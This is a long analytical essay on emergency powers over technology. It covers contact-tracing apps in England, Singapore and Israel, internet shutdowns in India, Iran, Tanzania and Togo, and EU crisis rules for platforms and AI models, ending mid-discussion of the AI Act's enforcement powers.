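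The objection to Apple and Google's role is that elected governments should decide how to weigh privacy against lives. The companies held no hearing and offered no appeal. Their design gave health officials no information about where people were catching the virus or how it spread through groups. The companies could also still block changes after the apps were running. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app in England and Wales that would have asked infected users to share a list of the venues they had visited, because the update broke the rule on location data.

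On balance, the companies' conditions seem to have served users well. But users were lucky that both companies preferred the protective design. Nothing obliged them to choose it, and with the same control over phones they could have helped governments build central databases. A legislature that wants this protection in the next emergency would do better to write the technical limit into law, so that companies cannot quietly drop it and any change is up to voters.

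### TraceTogether and the police

TraceTogether kept encrypted records of encounters on the user's phone or token for 25 days. If contact tracers needed the records, the user uploaded them and the government could decrypt them. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said that officials would use the data only for contact tracing.

On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already allowed the police to obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance (Mothership, 2021). By then the police had used the data in a murder case, according to The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving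 murder* (2021). About 78% of residents had joined the programme. An opposition MP pointed out that several ministers had repeated the assurance since mid-2020 and asked why nobody in the government had corrected them (Workers' Party, 2021).

The government acknowledged its error on 8 January and put a bill before Parliament on 1 February. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from Singapore's digital affairs ministry, sets out the bill's terms. Officials could use the data only for contact tracing or investigating seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping, serious sexual assault and drug offences that carry the death penalty. These limits overrode every other law. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both.

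The new law was much safer than a minister's word because it closed the gap that the police had used. But it also permanently allowed some of what the original promise had ruled out. People who had joined because of that promise could only accept the new terms or leave. The ministry reported that participation had passed 80% by February, which suggests that most people tolerated the change, but that figure counts everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, including people who had since stopped using them.

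The law required deletion "as soon as practicable" after the pandemic and set no date. The government deleted the data by 1 February 2024, about nine months after the WHO ended its emergency, and kept only the records from the murder case (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024)). Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit, because erasing data from servers is more complicated than deleting a file on a home computer. Setting a fixed date and requiring an outside check would have taken little effort. Phones using the Apple-Google system automatically erased codes after about two weeks, so their users did not have to trust an official to delete them.

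### Israel's security service

Israel tracked phones without asking people to install anything. Its domestic intelligence service, the Israel Security Agency (also called Shin Bet), already had a database known as "the Tool". Telephone companies had been sending it the whole country's communications metadata for nearly two decades, but the public learned of it only after the pandemic began (Cahane 2021, *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*).

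The health ministry gave the agency each patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency returned the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and the details of anyone who had been within about two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes. Those people then received a text message telling them to isolate for 14 days.

The agency began this work around 8 March 2020 without any legal basis, as Israel's state comptroller later found. The government issued emergency regulations a week later, but the newly elected parliament, the Knesset, had no committee to supervise them. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop five days later unless the Knesset set up the necessary committees, which it did on the last day. The government then replaced the regulations with a decision under the agency's own statute, which let the agency take on other tasks that served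 "essential national security interests".

In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), decided on 26 April, the Court accepted that this vague phrase could cover an epidemic while the danger was severe and imminent. It also held that urgency becomes a weaker justification over time, so the tracking could not continue past the end of April unless the government began passing a temporary law. If the infected person was a journalist, the agency needed consent to track them. A journalist who refused would have an ordinary interview and be asked to warn any sources. One judge added that any future law should keep the data out of criminal investigations and trials, a protection that Singapore turned out to lack.

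The law, which the Knesset passed in July 2020, let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, with a committee's approval and only if it had no suitable alternative. Although this sunset clause was strict on paper, the government renewed the authorisation almost automatically and put little effort into a civilian alternative, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). The law itself was due to expire in January 2021, but the Knesset had dissolved in December, so the law was extended under a general constitutional rule for laws that are about to lapse around an election.

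On 1 March 2021 the Court intervened again, by six votes to one. It left the law in place but found the government's authorisations unreasonable and disproportionate because they did not account for vaccination or the larger number of human contact tracers. From then on the agency could track only patients who refused to cooperate with an interview, and the government had to set clear criteria for any use. Courthouse News reported that Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, called the ruling "a crime against the health of Israeli citizens" and wrote that the tracking had saved 500 lives.

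The law expired that July, but the government revived the tracking in late November for the Omicron variant, using emergency regulations that lasted five days. The Court upheld the regulations because they were brief and narrow in scope, but the government let them lapse after Knesset members from several parties opposed a new law. The Court did a good deal to bring the programme under control. It acted fastest in March 2020, when it gave the Knesset a deadline. Its ruling on proportionality came nearly a year after the tracking began, and by then the agency had sent hundreds of thousands of people into isolation.

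### Evidence of benefit

The best figures on Israel's phone tracking come from the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, an audit covering the period to early August 2020. The security service had identified 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 (about 3.5%) later tested positive. Among contacts whom human tracers found through interviews, about 24% tested positive.

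As a rough measure of proportionality, for each infected person the agency found, about 27 others were ordered to isolate and never tested positive. If they all isolated for the full 14 days, that is about 380 days of isolation per case found, compared with about 44 days per case found through interviews. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agency, because people infected without symptoms may never have taken a test, and interviews pick up relatives, who are easy to find and likely to be infected. The agency's rate later rose to 7.3% on a calculation that allowed for relatives and duplicates. But the database also mixed up records of people on different floors of the same building. According to Verfassungsblog, about 40% of the messages proved unjustified when examined, and anyone who appealed had to stay isolated until the decision.

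The tracking found people whom interviews missed. The comptroller credited it with identifying almost 30% of the patients confirmed in the period, a large share for a health service short of interviewers. But the comptroller did not estimate how many infections the tracking prevented, and Kisch did not explain how he reached his figure of 500 lives.

Researchers studied the app in England and Wales more closely. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, covered its first three months, from 24 September to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. It sent about 1.7 million warnings, and 6% of the people it warned later tested positive. The first of the study's two estimates comes from a model that can be reduced to:

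cases averted ≈ warnings × share infected × later cases prevented per infected person

284,000 ≈ 1,700,000 × 0.06 × 2.8

The figure of 2.8 comes from the published total and includes people further down the chain of infection. It depends on how well users isolated, which is the least certain part of the model. In one British survey, only 11% of people in quarantine said that they had followed the rules properly, while other surveys found adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmission. Varying the assumptions gave totals from 108,000 to 450,000.

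For the second estimate, Wymant and colleagues compared neighbouring local authorities with different levels of app use. They estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases (95% confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000) over a period in which England and Wales recorded 1.9 million. The main risk of bias is that people who install such an app are also more careful in other ways. Areas with high app use had tended to have fewer cases even before the launch. That link disappeared when the researchers compared only areas with similar earlier case numbers, but they still could not rule out other differences, because the app had not been assigned to areas at random.

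A change to the app provides better evidence of cause and effect. On 29 October 2020 the developers made it more sensitive, and it began sending 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user. The estimated benefit then rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, according to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates that contact tracing through the app averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. The benefit was probably substantial, but its size remains uncertain.

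The privacy rules caused some of that uncertainty. One of the researchers wrote that the app's design had left the team with "very little data to work with" (Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*). This is a drawback of technical limits on data, since a government that cannot quantify a measure's benefit will struggle to show that the measure is proportionate. Still, anonymous totals were enough to produce a useful estimate, and Israel's far more detailed records have not produced a better one.

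The app was not much more accurate than Israel's database. Its 6% was probably an underestimate, because contacts without symptoms could not get a free test until spring 2021, but even so, most of the people the app warned were not infected. The consequences for them were milder than in Israel, because they had no legal duty to follow the app's warnings and could switch tracing off. Many users did so in the summer of 2021, when the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million by late September, which reduced the app's reach while the virus was still spreading widely.

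## Internet shutdowns ordered through telecom companies

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut or severe slowing of people's connections. A government usually imposes one by ordering telecom companies to cut off everyone in an area, including people who have nothing to do with the danger. Those affected cannot opt out, whereas users of the contact-tracing app in England and Wales could switch it off. India has detailed rules for shutdown orders, and its Supreme Court strengthened them in 2020 after a long blackout in Kashmir. But Indian officials often fail to publish their orders, and a day-long shutdown is usually over before a judge can examine it.

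### How a government cuts off the internet

The legal power to order a shutdown usually comes from a telecommunications statute or a condition in the operator's licence. India long relied on its Telegraph Act of 1885, which let officials stop messages in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. In the United States, the president's wartime power over wire networks could serve the same purpose. An official sends the order to each operator, whose engineers carry it out.

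A shutdown can take several forms. In Kashmir in 2019, the authorities cut off mobile, landline and internet service together. In Delhi in 2026, authorities stopped only mobile data, so people with Wi-Fi or broadband stayed online. Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps during school exams, and Togo has slowed connections until they were almost useless.

A telecom company has much less leverage over a government than Apple had over the French government in the dispute about France's contact-tracing app. It needs a licence and radio frequencies from the government giving the order, and the police can reach its masts and staff.

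### Access Now's count

The digital rights group Access Now has tracked shutdowns since 2016. Its latest annual report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together about half the total. Pakistan had 20, Russia 19, Iran 11, Tanzania 8, and Iraq and Palestine 7 each.

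Access Now and its partner organisations count shutdowns using network measurements, news reports and personal accounts. They miss some shutdowns and add others years later. They also count blocks on a single app and foreign attacks on networks, so not every case began with an order to a company. They count each exam period as one shutdown, however many times the government cuts the connection. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 involved 36 nationwide cuts and another 16 in the Kurdistan region.

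The ranking is therefore a poor measure of severity. The Internet Society (2026), which also measures duration, ranks China first by number of days because of one very long case. Even the number of shutdowns in one country varies by source. SFLC.in, an Indian legal non-profit, recorded 54 in India in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026).

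Armed conflict accounted for 125 of the shutdowns Access Now counted, protests and political instability for 64, elections for 12 and exams for 11. Governments usually say they are protecting national security or public safety. Some of these reasons are plausible. Russia, for example, has linked shutdowns to drone threats, and a drone can use a mobile network to navigate. Preventing exam cheating is a much weaker reason to disconnect a whole country, since schools can collect pupils' phones at the door. Indian law requires publication. Elsewhere, governments publicly acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns during protests.

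### Kashmir and the Supreme Court of India

India issued rules for shutdowns in 2017. A senior official had to give written reasons for an order, and a review committee had to meet within five working days to check that it was lawful. The rules set no maximum length for a shutdown and did not require officials to publish anything.

On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut off all communications in the Kashmir valley, and the next day the government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, said she could not publish its Srinagar edition for about two months. Her lawsuit led to the Supreme Court of India's decision in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020).

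The government's lawyers pointed to Kashmir's long history of terrorism and argued that messages from abroad and faked images could set off violence. They said that officials could not separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens, and that the authorities had tried blocking only certain websites in 2017 and had failed. The other side cited the 2017 blocks as proof that a milder measure was available. The Court did not settle this dispute, but held that the state should at least have tried to find out whether it could block social media alone.

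The Court had trouble reviewing the shutdown because the government would not produce all its orders. The government first claimed they were privileged, then supplied samples and said the orders changed too often to produce them all, an excuse the Court rejected.

In its judgment of 10 January 2020, the Court held that the constitution protects free speech and business conducted over the internet. Officials may suspend services only when this is "necessary" and "unavoidable", and they must consider less intrusive measures first. They may not suspend services indefinitely. They must publish every order so that people can challenge it, and the review committee must review a continuing shutdown every seven working days. The Court also told the authorities to consider immediately restoring access to hospitals, government websites and limited online banking.

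The judgment did much less for people in Kashmir, who had already spent five months under restrictions. The Court told the authorities to review their own orders, partly because it had not seen all of them and could not tell which were still in force. It did not strike down the shutdown or order full restoration. The government thus benefited from withholding the orders. *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, notes that the Court imposed no penalty for this, and that the government eased the restrictions only gradually while keeping mobile internet slow. In May 2020, the Court was considering petitions against a rule limiting Kashmir's mobile users to 2G speeds (Supreme Court of India, 2020).

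India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* put much of the judgment into written law. The home secretary of the national or state government must publish each order with reasons, define the area and services it covers, and limit it to 15 days. In unavoidable circumstances, a senior official below the home secretary may issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. Before issuing an order, the official must consider whether other reasonable means would work. The order then goes in writing to a designated officer at each company. However, the rules do not stop the home secretary from issuing another order when the first expires.

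### Whether Indian officials comply

Compliance with the duty to publish has been poor. Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, examined 428 shutdowns recorded between 2020 and 2024 and found that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. SFLC.in's *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act* found that practice still departed from the law after the 2024 rules took effect. SFLC.in has also criticised orders in the state of Assam for giving no end date, an omission that both the judgment and the rules forbid.

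In July 2026, students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, over the leak of an entrance exam, and the home ministry suspended mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of it. Operators told customers by text message, but the government had not published the order, according to The Indian Express' *Mobile internet shutdown in parts of central Delhi*.

SFLC.in petitioned the Delhi High Court against six orders that the ministry had issued in seven days. According to The Free Press Journal's *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar*, the petition claimed that the orders repeated the statute's phrases without giving any facts, and that an under-secretary had signed them although the rules require someone more senior. The judges agreed to hear the case urgently on Friday 24 July, but formatting errors in the petition kept it off that day's list.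 Over the weekend the education minister resigned, the protest ended and the internet came back. SFLC.in withdrew the petition on Monday, according to ETV Bharat's *Plea Against Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar Withdrawn From Delhi HC* (2026), so the court never ruled on the orders.

The government cut mobile internet again for 24 hours from the evening of 9 October, this time within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of government, before a protest over alleged electoral irregularities. On 11 October the Supreme Court said that "internet facilities should function unhindered". The home secretary, Govind Mohan, asked the Court to change its order so that officials could still suspend services when necessary. According to Outlook India's *Centre Defends October 10 Delhi Internet Shutdown In Supreme Court*, he argued that the shutdown had been brief, covered a defined area and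 left broadband running. Mohan also apologised to the Court, but the contempt case against him concerned restrictions on trains, according to National Herald's *Delhi protest*.

Mohan's argument has some force, since a one-day cut to mobile data in part of a city is far milder than what happened in Kashmir. But a review committee that has five days to meet may not see a 24-hour order until it has expired. The committee for national orders consists of three senior civil servants, including the government's most senior one, and each state's committee is also made up of officials. The committees' decisions are hard to assess because they are not routinely made public. SFLC.in asked the High Court to make the government produce the committee's proceedings, and Maheshwari and Daka want a central database of them.

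SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* proposes adding retired judges and independent experts to the committees and requiring automatic judicial review of any shutdown longer than 24 hours. Adding these members seems sensible, but the 24-hour threshold would exclude most of the July shutdowns in Delhi, which lasted between eight and 24 hours according to NDTV's *8 Times In 10 Months* (2026). To cover those shutdowns, judges would need to treat consecutive orders for the same place as one shutdown.

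India uses shutdowns less than it once did. SFLC.in counted 136 in 2018 and 32 in 2026 up to 10 October. The judgment may have contributed to the fall, but the number first rose from 109 in 2019 to 132 in 2020, the year of the ruling. Delhi, where officials have the least excuse for not knowing the law, had more shutdowns in 2026 than any other part of the country.

### Blackouts in Iran and Tanzania

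In January 2026 Iran's government responded to mass protests with one of the longest and most complete internet blackouts the country had experienced. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in the unrest and was still investigating more than 11,730 other cases. Rosson and Anthonio describe the blackout as a clear effort to hide abuses. Millions of Iranians also lost internet access in March, during the war with the United States and Israel. No legal limit appears to have restrained the government.

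Tanzania's government shut down the internet nationwide for five days from 29 October 2025, while security forces attacked people protesting over an election. Residents filmed the shootings, and activists sent out some of the footage in small batches during the shutdown. The rest became evidence after the connection returned.

Access Now found 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. This does not prove that the shutdowns caused the abuses, because a government willing to shoot protesters is also likely to cut their internet. But a shutdown weakens other safeguards. People who want to challenge the order struggle to reach a lawyer, and journalists cannot report what officials are doing, so misuse is easier to hide than with most other emergency measures.

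### The West African court's ruling on Togo

In September 2017 Togo's government restricted internet access during protests for a two-term limit for presidents. Seven organisations and a journalist challenged the restriction in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The government replied that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it feared a civil war.

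The ECOWAS Court's *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020) held that internet access is a "derivative right" that the law must protect because people need it to exercise their freedom of expression. The judges accepted that national security can justify limits on this freedom, but only under a law that sets out the conditions. Togo could not cite such a law, so the Court found that its internet shutdown violated the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Court awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs, then about $3,400, and ordered Togo to prevent another shutdown and pass laws that protect free expression.

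The ruling is clear but narrow. Because no law authorised the shutdown, the Court did not have to decide whether it was proportionate. A government could try to meet the same objection by passing a law that allows almost any shutdown. The applicants asked the Court to condemn a Togolese bill that they said would do this, and the Court refused.

Togo's government restricted internet access again in 2025. After protests against a new constitution began in June, it blocked Facebook, YouTube, Signal, Telegram and the search engine DuckDuckGo. It also slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September, a total of about 1,000 hours. The earlier ruling had compensated eight applicants but had not changed how the government responded to protests. The ECOWAS Court (2025) has since ruled against Senegal over shutdowns in 2023, almost two years after they happened.

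### Harm to civilians and the effect on violence

Financial losses are the easiest to estimate. The applicants in the Togo case put the cost to the economy at $1.8 million and cited a UN expert's range of $1.7 million to $2.7 million. Compensation totaled about $27,000, so nearly everyone who lost money received nothing. In Delhi, a tea seller near the protest told The Indian Express that business was down because customers could not make their usual small digital payments.

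The danger to life and health is harder to measure, partly because a blackout stops hospitals and families from reporting harm. When the authorities in the Democratic Republic of Congo shut down the internet in January 2025 during fighting around Goma, a UN official said this severely hindered the humanitarian response. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar where the army cut phones and internet that month, people had no way to warn each other of air strikes. An aid worker said residents had learned to run for shelter whenever the signal disappeared.

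The case for a shutdown depends on whether it prevents enough violence to outweigh these losses. Suppose a civil war in Togo would cost $5 billion. In purely financial terms, a shutdown that cost $2.7 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of war by about 0.05 percentage points ($2.7 million ÷ $5 billion). But a shutdown could also raise the risk of war by angering people, or by stopping organisers from calling off a march and officials from correcting a rumour. If it did, it would not be worth its cost, however terrible the war would be.

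The evidence from Delhi that shutdowns prevent disorder is weak. On 20 July mobile data was failing by 10 am, yet protesters tried to break through barricades, and police used batons and tear gas. There were more clashes two days later, and the protest ended when the minister resigned. After the October shutdown, the police commissioner told the Supreme Court that police measures had helped avert serious disorder, according to The Tribune's *CJP protests*. But the police had also refused permission for the protest and restricted gatherings, so the shutdown's effect cannot be separated from the effect of those measures.

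India has the records for a better test. SFLC.in counted 764 shutdowns there from 2018 to 2025, and the Internet Society says they are almost always local. Researchers could compare districts with similar unrest, much as the study of the app in England and Wales compared neighbouring areas. They would have to account for officials' tendency to order shutdowns where they already expect violence. A government that wants to keep using this power should have to publish such a comparison.

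### What telecom companies have done

Companies have mostly complied with shutdown orders while publicizing them. In June 2019 Myanmar's government ordered operators to suspend the internet in nine western townships, where the army was fighting an insurgent group. The Norwegian company Telenor obeyed, but it named the ministry responsible and published the official reason, that people were using the internet to coordinate illegal activities. It also asked for a fuller explanation and argued for keeping access open for humanitarian purposes, according to TRT World's *Myanmar imposes internet blockade in restive Rakhine state*. An army spokesman said the army knew nothing about the shutdown, so the public could at least learn from Telenor's statement who had ordered it.

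Indian operators disclosed less in July 2026. In text messages, they blamed the shutdown on a government directive but did not say who had issued it or why, and the three largest companies did not answer The Indian Express's questions. Under the 2024 rules, each company receives a written copy of the order. If the law also required companies to publish that copy immediately, officials could no longer keep an order secret by failing to post it themselves.

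A company can also limit the damage by reading an order narrowly. In Delhi, the disruption reached a metro station more than two kilometres from the protest site, although the order covered a radius of about 1.5 kilometres. A mobile mast's coverage rarely matches a circle on a map, but a company that fears punishment has little reason to risk leaving too many people connected. More precise cuts seem possible. The applicants in the Togo case said the government had told operators to keep diplomatic and government services online while they cut off everyone else. If so, operators could also have kept hospitals online.

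Operators have rarely led the legal challenges. An editor and a politician brought the Kashmir case, a legal non-profit brought the one in Delhi, and campaign groups and a journalist sued Togo. In Kenya, a bloggers' association and its partners have challenged four shutdowns. An operator loses some revenue during a shutdown but could lose its licence by fighting the government. Its customers have more to gain from a ruling. Customers can sue in time only if they know what the order says, which is a strong reason to make companies publish it.

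A telecom company can leave the country as a last resort. Telenor sold its Myanmar business in 2022, the year after a military coup. After leaving, a company no longer has to carry out the government's orders, but its customers are left with an operator that may be more willing to obey.

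## EU crisis rules for online platforms and AI models

In March 2022 the European Union ordered network operators and platforms in all its member states to block a few Russian state broadcasters. It did this through a sanction because it had no emergency law for online services. It has since adopted three laws that it could use in a crisis. The Digital Services Act covers large platforms, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act covers essential goods and services, and the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take an AI model off the European market. The first two compel very little because they leave companies so much choice. The AI Act's power is much stronger but has no time limit, and the Commission would struggle to use it within hours.

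### The ban on Russian state broadcasters

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote, adopted the ban on 1 March. The ban forbade "operators" to broadcast anything from the listed outlets or to help others do so, and it expressly covered cable, satellite, internet providers, video-sharing platforms and apps. It would expire on 31 July unless the Council renewed it. The Council gave no warning to RT France, one of the listed outlets, which was a French company funded almost entirely by the Russian state.

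RT France sued on 8 March. In *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), the General Court of the European Union refused a stay on 30 March and upheld the ban on 27 July, four days before it was first due to expire. Agence Europe's *Russian invasion of Ukraine, General Court of EU rejects RT France’s request* described the case's duration of four months and 19 days as a record for the court. By comparison, Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory over an asset freeze.

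RT France complained that it had received no hearing. The EU had been allowed to freeze Kadi's money without warning so that he could not move it first. That exception did not obviously apply to RT France, which had nothing to move, but the court extended it to measures so urgent that a delay would make them ineffective. The court added that a hearing could not have changed the result, because the evidence was RT France's own programmes and articles, which the public had already seen.

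That second reason would rarely apply to an AI emergency, because the developer might be able to show from its private logs that it had already fixed the fault, or that another company's model was responsible.

The court then tested whether the ban's limit on free expression had a legal basis, left the essence of the right intact, served a recognised public interest and was proportionate. On the essence of the right, the court relied on the ban being temporary and reversible, and noted that RT France could still make programmes and broadcast them outside the EU. RT France replied that a broadcaster that cannot broadcast is likely to go bankrupt, which is hard to reverse.

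To assess proportionality, the court considered several milder measures, such as banning only some content or requiring a warning banner. It agreed with the Council that filtering a rolling news channel was impossible in practice and that a banner would achieve little, though it cited no evidence about how viewers respond to banners. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) wrote in *Case Law, EU* that the judgment raised serious questions and was arguably a "deeply-problematic" application of the law on free expression.

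The court's reasoning is much more convincing for the first weeks of the war than for the years that followed. The court stressed the urgency of the first days and the ban's fixed expiry date. It also read the ban as lasting only while both the aggression and the propaganda continued. But the Council decides whether to renew the ban, which was initially set to last five months and was still in force in July 2026, more than four years after the original decision.

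The ban has also reached people who had little reason to think it applied to them. Three people in Germany face criminal proceedings for posting RT videos on a free website funded by donations. A German court asked the EU's highest court whether they were "operators". In July 2026 the EU court answered that the word covers anyone responsible for making the content available, even briefly or without earning money from it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026). Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) points out that this ruling conflicts with the Commission's published guidance. An emergency order that carries criminal penalties should specify exactly whom it binds, since people cannot safely rely on an official's explanation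 of it.

Two Dutch companies that had to carry out the ban, A2B Connect and BIT, also challenged it in 2022. The court had fast-tracked RT France's case, but it did not rule on theirs, *Case T‑307/22* (2025), until March 2025.

### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also led the Commission to propose a standing crisis power over platforms. Negotiators added it to the Digital Services Act in March 2022, late in the talks. The power applies only to very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). It covers an AI developer only if the Commission has designated one of the developer's services as such a platform or search engine.

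Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a crisis exists when "extraordinary circumstances" lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The examples in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 91* include war, terrorism, earthquakes and pandemics. The list is open-ended, so a technological emergency could qualify, for instance if AI agents flooded social media with false evacuation orders.

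The Commission can act only after a board of national regulators recommends action by simple majority, with one vote for each member state. The Commission may then order a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures to reduce that contribution and report on the results. The order must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and must give the company a reasonable time to comply.

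The company chooses the measures, such as changing its recommendation system, labelling posts or moderating more strictly. If the Commission thinks the measures are ineffective or disproportionate, it can consult the board and require the company to review them. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* notes that a company could technically carry out the review and keep its measures unchanged, though the paper expects the Commission to have more influence in practice.

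Article 36 lets the platform choose which measures to take. This protects speech, because the Commission cannot use the article to order the removal of a particular post. But it would be a poor way to stop a dangerous system quickly, because a platform that had to protect the public within an hour would need to know exactly what to switch off.

An order under Article 36 lasts at most three months. On the board's recommendation, the Commission may extend it by up to three more months or end it early. The article does not specify whether the Commission may extend an order twice, or issue a new one when the first runs out. India's 15-day limit on shutdown orders has the same gap.

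The Commission must publish its decision and report at least monthly to the board of national regulators. It must also report to the European Parliament and the Council every year after the decision, and in any event three months after the crisis ends. Parliament never votes on the order. The Commission would find it harder than Indian officials do to keep an order unpublished, because the board would have recommended the order.

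The first draft had fewer limits. In April 2022, 38 civil society groups objected that it would let the Commission "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency", with a vague definition and no time limit. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* criticised the "last-minute scramble" to add the power and warned that it could restrict information for millions of people. Negotiators then added the three-month limit and the requirement for the board's recommendation.

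EU lawmakers left the definition of a crisis in the Digital Services Act (DSA) broad. An emerging conflict can count as a crisis before any fighting starts, and the DSA Observatory worries that overlapping crises could make the emergency powers routine. That danger seems smaller than in the first draft of the law, since a majority of national regulators would have to agree before the Commission could use the powers. But the regulators are unelected and may fear the same threats as the Commission.

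The Commission appears never to have used Article 36, so the article's safeguards are untested. An important open question is whether the board would ever refuse to recommend an order.

Article 48 lets the Commission invite platforms to draw up voluntary crisis protocols in advance. These might provide for displaying official information, naming a contact person or assigning more staff to complaints. The Commission can ask for changes but cannot impose them. Very large platforms still face some pressure, because independent auditors check whether they keep to the protocols they have joined, and the Commission can count a failure against them when it examines how they manage risks. The protocols may be more useful than Article 36 in the first hours of a crisis, because companies can rehearse them. Their weakness is that the Commission need only "aim to ensure" that a protocol says what counts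 as a crisis, how long the measures last and how it protects rights.

### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) deals with shortages and closed borders. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, member states restricted the movement of people and goods, and the EU was slow to obtain protective equipment. The Act lists large-scale cyberattacks among the crises that might need a quicker response. It has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*.

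It has three stages. In ordinary times, governments warn each other of serious incidents and the Commission runs a stress test at least every two years. If a crisis could develop into an emergency within six months, the Council can activate a "vigilance mode", in which national authorities monitor the supply of critical goods and services. The Council can activate the "emergency mode" when "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that a crisis is obstructing free movement and affecting at least one vital sector.

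The Commission proposes activating either mode after consulting a board of national representatives, and the Council decides. An activation lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time, with no overall limit. Having one body propose and another decide guards well against false alarms. It guards less well against an emergency that nobody wants to end, because the Council cannot end the mode early unless the Commission proposes it. The European Parliament has an observer on the board and receives information, but has no vote.

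Even in an emergency, the Commission has little power to compel companies. It must first ask them to provide information voluntarily. If that fails, it can send a company a formal decision requiring it to supply data on production, stocks and disruptions, or explain why it cannot. The company has up to 20 working days to answer and can challenge the decision in court. It may refuse if answering would significantly disrupt its operations. The Commission may use the data only for a compatible purpose and must erase it when it is no longer needed.

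The Commission may also ask a company to put an order for scarce goods ahead of its other orders. The company may refuse. If it accepts, the request becomes binding, the company receives a fair price that reflects the business it gives up, and it is not liable for breaking the contracts it had to postpone. A company that deliberately breaks its promise can be fined up to €100,000. The Commission originally wanted the power to impose such orders without consent, but lawmakers removed it after sharp criticism, according to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, a law journal article.

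The Act places stricter limits on governments than on companies. During an emergency, member states may not impose open-ended restrictions, ban exports of crisis goods to one another, discriminate by nationality among people with free movement rights, or stop those people from returning home. They must explain new restrictions on movement to the public and send the reasons to the Commission. Few other emergency rules anywhere protect people in one country from measures that another country takes in a panic.

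In an AI emergency, this law could help people who had lost a service, for example by showing where replacement equipment was available, but it gives no power to shut anything down. It excludes semiconductors and electricity, so the Commission cannot use it to find out who holds spare AI chips or to ask a chipmaker to supply hospitals first.

### The AI Act's powers over models

The AI Act gives the Commission its most direct power over AI. This power covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025,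 full enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The law firm CMS noted that the draft rules let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can then request safety measures or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

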